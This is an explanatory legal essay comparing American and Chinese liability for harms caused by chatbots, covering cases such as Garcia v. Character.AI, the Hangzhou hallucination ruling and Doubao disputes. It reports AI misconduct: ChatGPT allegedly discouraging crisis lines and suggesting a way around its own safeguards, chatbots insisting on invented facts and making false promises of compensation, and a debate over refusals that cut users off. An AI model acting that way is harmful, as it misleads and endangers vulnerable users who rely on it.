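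The last condition raises the problem of censorship, because few Americans would call Doubao better overall if its political restrictions came with it. The family could avoid this problem by proposing only one of Doubao's features, such as how it responds to a crisis.

Stricter refusals can also hurt users. Carrier wants "hard stops" that end conversations about self-harm. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot makes 100 worse and persuades 300 to get help. If a hard stop protected 90 of the first group but kept 30% of the second, also 90 people, from getting that help, it would hurt as many people as it protected. Researchers lack good figures on how often refusals hurt people.

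Alice Carrier disliked crisis lines, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed that they could "feel downright dangerous". A chatbot that only gave her a crisis line's number and stopped talking might not have helped her either. One that kept talking, challenged her despair and helped her reach someone she trusted might have been better.

Plaintiffs can often cite American chatbots as alternative designs more easily than Chinese ones. American chatbots serve a similar market, and some have done well in tests where GPT-4o did badly. A plaintiff might also point to OpenAI's own later models. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a company's later improvements to prove a defect, but may admit them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. California's courts are more permissive in strict liability cases. The restriction on later improvements doesn't apply to a rival's design.

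### What American courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in 2025 in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the judge rejected the company's categorical argument about software and let the strict liability claim over the app's design proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

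The distinction between design and expression limits the avoidability argument. Missing age checks are clearly part of an app's design, but a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is both a result of its design and a form of expression. Most comparisons of American and Chinese chatbots cover only the replies.

The judge's early refusal to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech did not settle the First Amendment question. She let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, as National Law Review explains, and no appeals court ruled. The Tech Justice Law Project therefore went too far in concluding that the First Amendment "does not apply here". AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that chatbot output is protected speech. If courts agreed, most injury claims would probably fail unless plaintiffs could meet the demanding test for incitement.

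In three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI contested in October 2026 whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow argues in the same litigation that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

In February 2026 a San Francisco court decided to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Those cases could provide a more detailed answer on design defects. Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). This claim rests on comparing the chatbot with a doctor, so it doesn't depend on finding a safer chatbot.

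In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state wants a court to declare ChatGPT and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

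On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He wants to halt ChatGPT's development and place restrictions on OpenAI, which he says has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling on the request has been found. The avoidability argument would do little to support a complete halt, because if a safer design exists, the court could order OpenAI to adopt it instead.

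### The Chinese fault standard

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The ruling became widely known in January 2026.

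The court held that the chatbot couldn't make a binding promise for itself or the company. It also classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove the company was at fault. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) gives the court's reasons: such a service has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous, its provider can't sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and strict liability might hold back the industry.

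Traynor favored strict liability because manufacturers could anticipate dangers better than the public. The two approaches therefore differ partly over how much control developers have, which researchers can test. When models from several companies get the same messages and some respond far more safely than others, developers evidently have considerable control over their models' general behavior, even if they can't predict every answer.

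The court described three duties:

1. The provider must keep out content that the law prohibits. In the view of Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, generating such content is enough to put the provider at fault.
2. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with timely warnings when major interests are at stake.
3. It must take the measures common in its industry to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before it answers.

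The company had met the second and third duties, and Liang couldn't prove that he had lost anything or that the false answer had affected his application. The third duty makes comparisons with other chatbots directly relevant, but it also lets a company pass by reaching the market average, a standard under which the tugboat owners might have won.

Chinese courts hold AI companies liable when they find fault. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China*, a court ruled in April 2026 that Baidu had defamed a lawyer whose name appeared in AI-generated results about crimes. He had complained repeatedly, but Baidu failed to remove all of the content. Another court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over mass-produced fake reviews (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*).

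A dispute over a flight refund could show what happens when a chatbot's false answer costs someone money. In May 2026 a man canceled a flight after Doubao told him the fee would be 5%. The fee was actually 40%, and he lost 600 yuan (about $90). Doubao then generated a compensation agreement, but he was never paid. It also assured him he could win a lawsuit without a lawyer. He said he had sued on 12 May, but the outcome is unknown.

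Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, Doubao's promise wouldn't bind its operator. But unlike Liang, this man had a real loss, so the main obstacle would be proving fault. In the suit over a burial date, the same operator denied any fault, while the plaintiff argued that a general warning was inadequate and that the user agreement unfairly shifted responsibility to him (财通社, *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话*, 2026). A lawyer quoted by 中国新闻周刊 said a wrong answer alone would clearly not be enough. Another lawyer, quoted in *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责* (顾, 2026), said a paid subscription wouldn't change the company's duties much either.

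A death would probably lead to a stricter inquiry. The Hangzhou court said that services for healthcare, psychological counseling or emotional companionship have heightened duties, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers who wrote the article consider it an open question exactly what duties are owed to a vulnerable user who suffers mental harm or dies.

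In *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, Su considers how Chinese law would treat a death like Sewell Setzer's. Su argues that a companion chatbot could reasonably count as a product, but expects a court to ask whether the company had met its duty of care. Under that approach, Su treats Character.AI's later safety changes as effectively admitting earlier negligence. The changes alone don't show negligence, because a company may add a safeguard after a death reveals a danger it couldn't have foreseen.

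China's companion rules could now make fault easier to prove, for example if a company ignored a clear suicide attempt and never contacted the user's guardian. The family would still have to show that earlier intervention would probably have helped. Damages might also be small in some cases. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (徐, 2025) argues that providers should usually pay modest compensation for violations of personality rights and nothing for emotional distress. It is unclear whether courts would apply that reasoning to a death.

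### Open-weight models across borders

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights and an American company uses them to build a companion app. The company adds a romantic character and trains the model to stop suggesting hotlines because the suggestions interrupt the conversation, and a user in Ohio then dies.

The Garcia case offers some guidance on the Chinese developer's liability. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge allowed claims against Google as a component maker because it had allegedly helped integrate its models into Character.AI's app and supplied essential infrastructure. A developer that only published its weights would have a stronger defense. It could still be liable if the model was defective when released, but the family would have to distinguish that defect from the American company's changes. They would also need an American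 court with jurisdiction over the developer, and might struggle to collect any award in China. Given these obstacles, they would probably sue the American company.

If the countries were reversed, the Chinese company running the app would again be the more likely defendant. Ivy Liang concludes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts expect more of companies that have more control and benefit commercially. In a copyright case over the Japanese character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held a platform liable because it let users create and share image models without taking the necessary preventive measures (Hogan Lovells). By that reasoning, the company that shapes an app and profits from its conversations bears more responsibility than a distant developer that can't see them.

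The argument that a harm was avoidable is strongest when two companies use the same model. For example, an American company might build an app on a Chinese developer's model. If the developer's own app handled the same conversations safely, its safeguards would be a realistic alternative for the American company. If both apps failed in the same way, the fault would more likely be in the model.

### Dividing the duties

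Responsibility should depend on what each party can know and change.

| Party | What it controls | Reasonable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and the decision to release | Test long conversations and indirect signs of danger, disclose known failures, and hold back weights that are too dangerous to release |
| Deployer | Characters, instructions, memory, age limits and monitoring | Test the finished app, keep important safeguards, respond to crises and fix reported problems |
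| User | Questions and decisions | Check important advice and avoid deliberately disabling safeguards, as far as age and health allow |

An open-weight developer can't recall every copy of a model, so most of its duties come before release. OpenAI and ByteDance each develop and deploy their own main chatbots, so neither can blame a separate developer or deployer for a missing safeguard.

A Hangzhou judge quoted by 宋 and 吴 advised the public to use chatbots as aids for writing and looking things up, and to check their answers. That is fair advice for someone choosing a university, but much less useful to a 14-year-old attached to a companion character or to someone whose illness makes a delusion seem true.

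A user who deliberately gets around safeguards may share responsibility, and many American courts would reduce the damages accordingly. But Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around its safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI has a weak case for blaming Raine for using that workaround.
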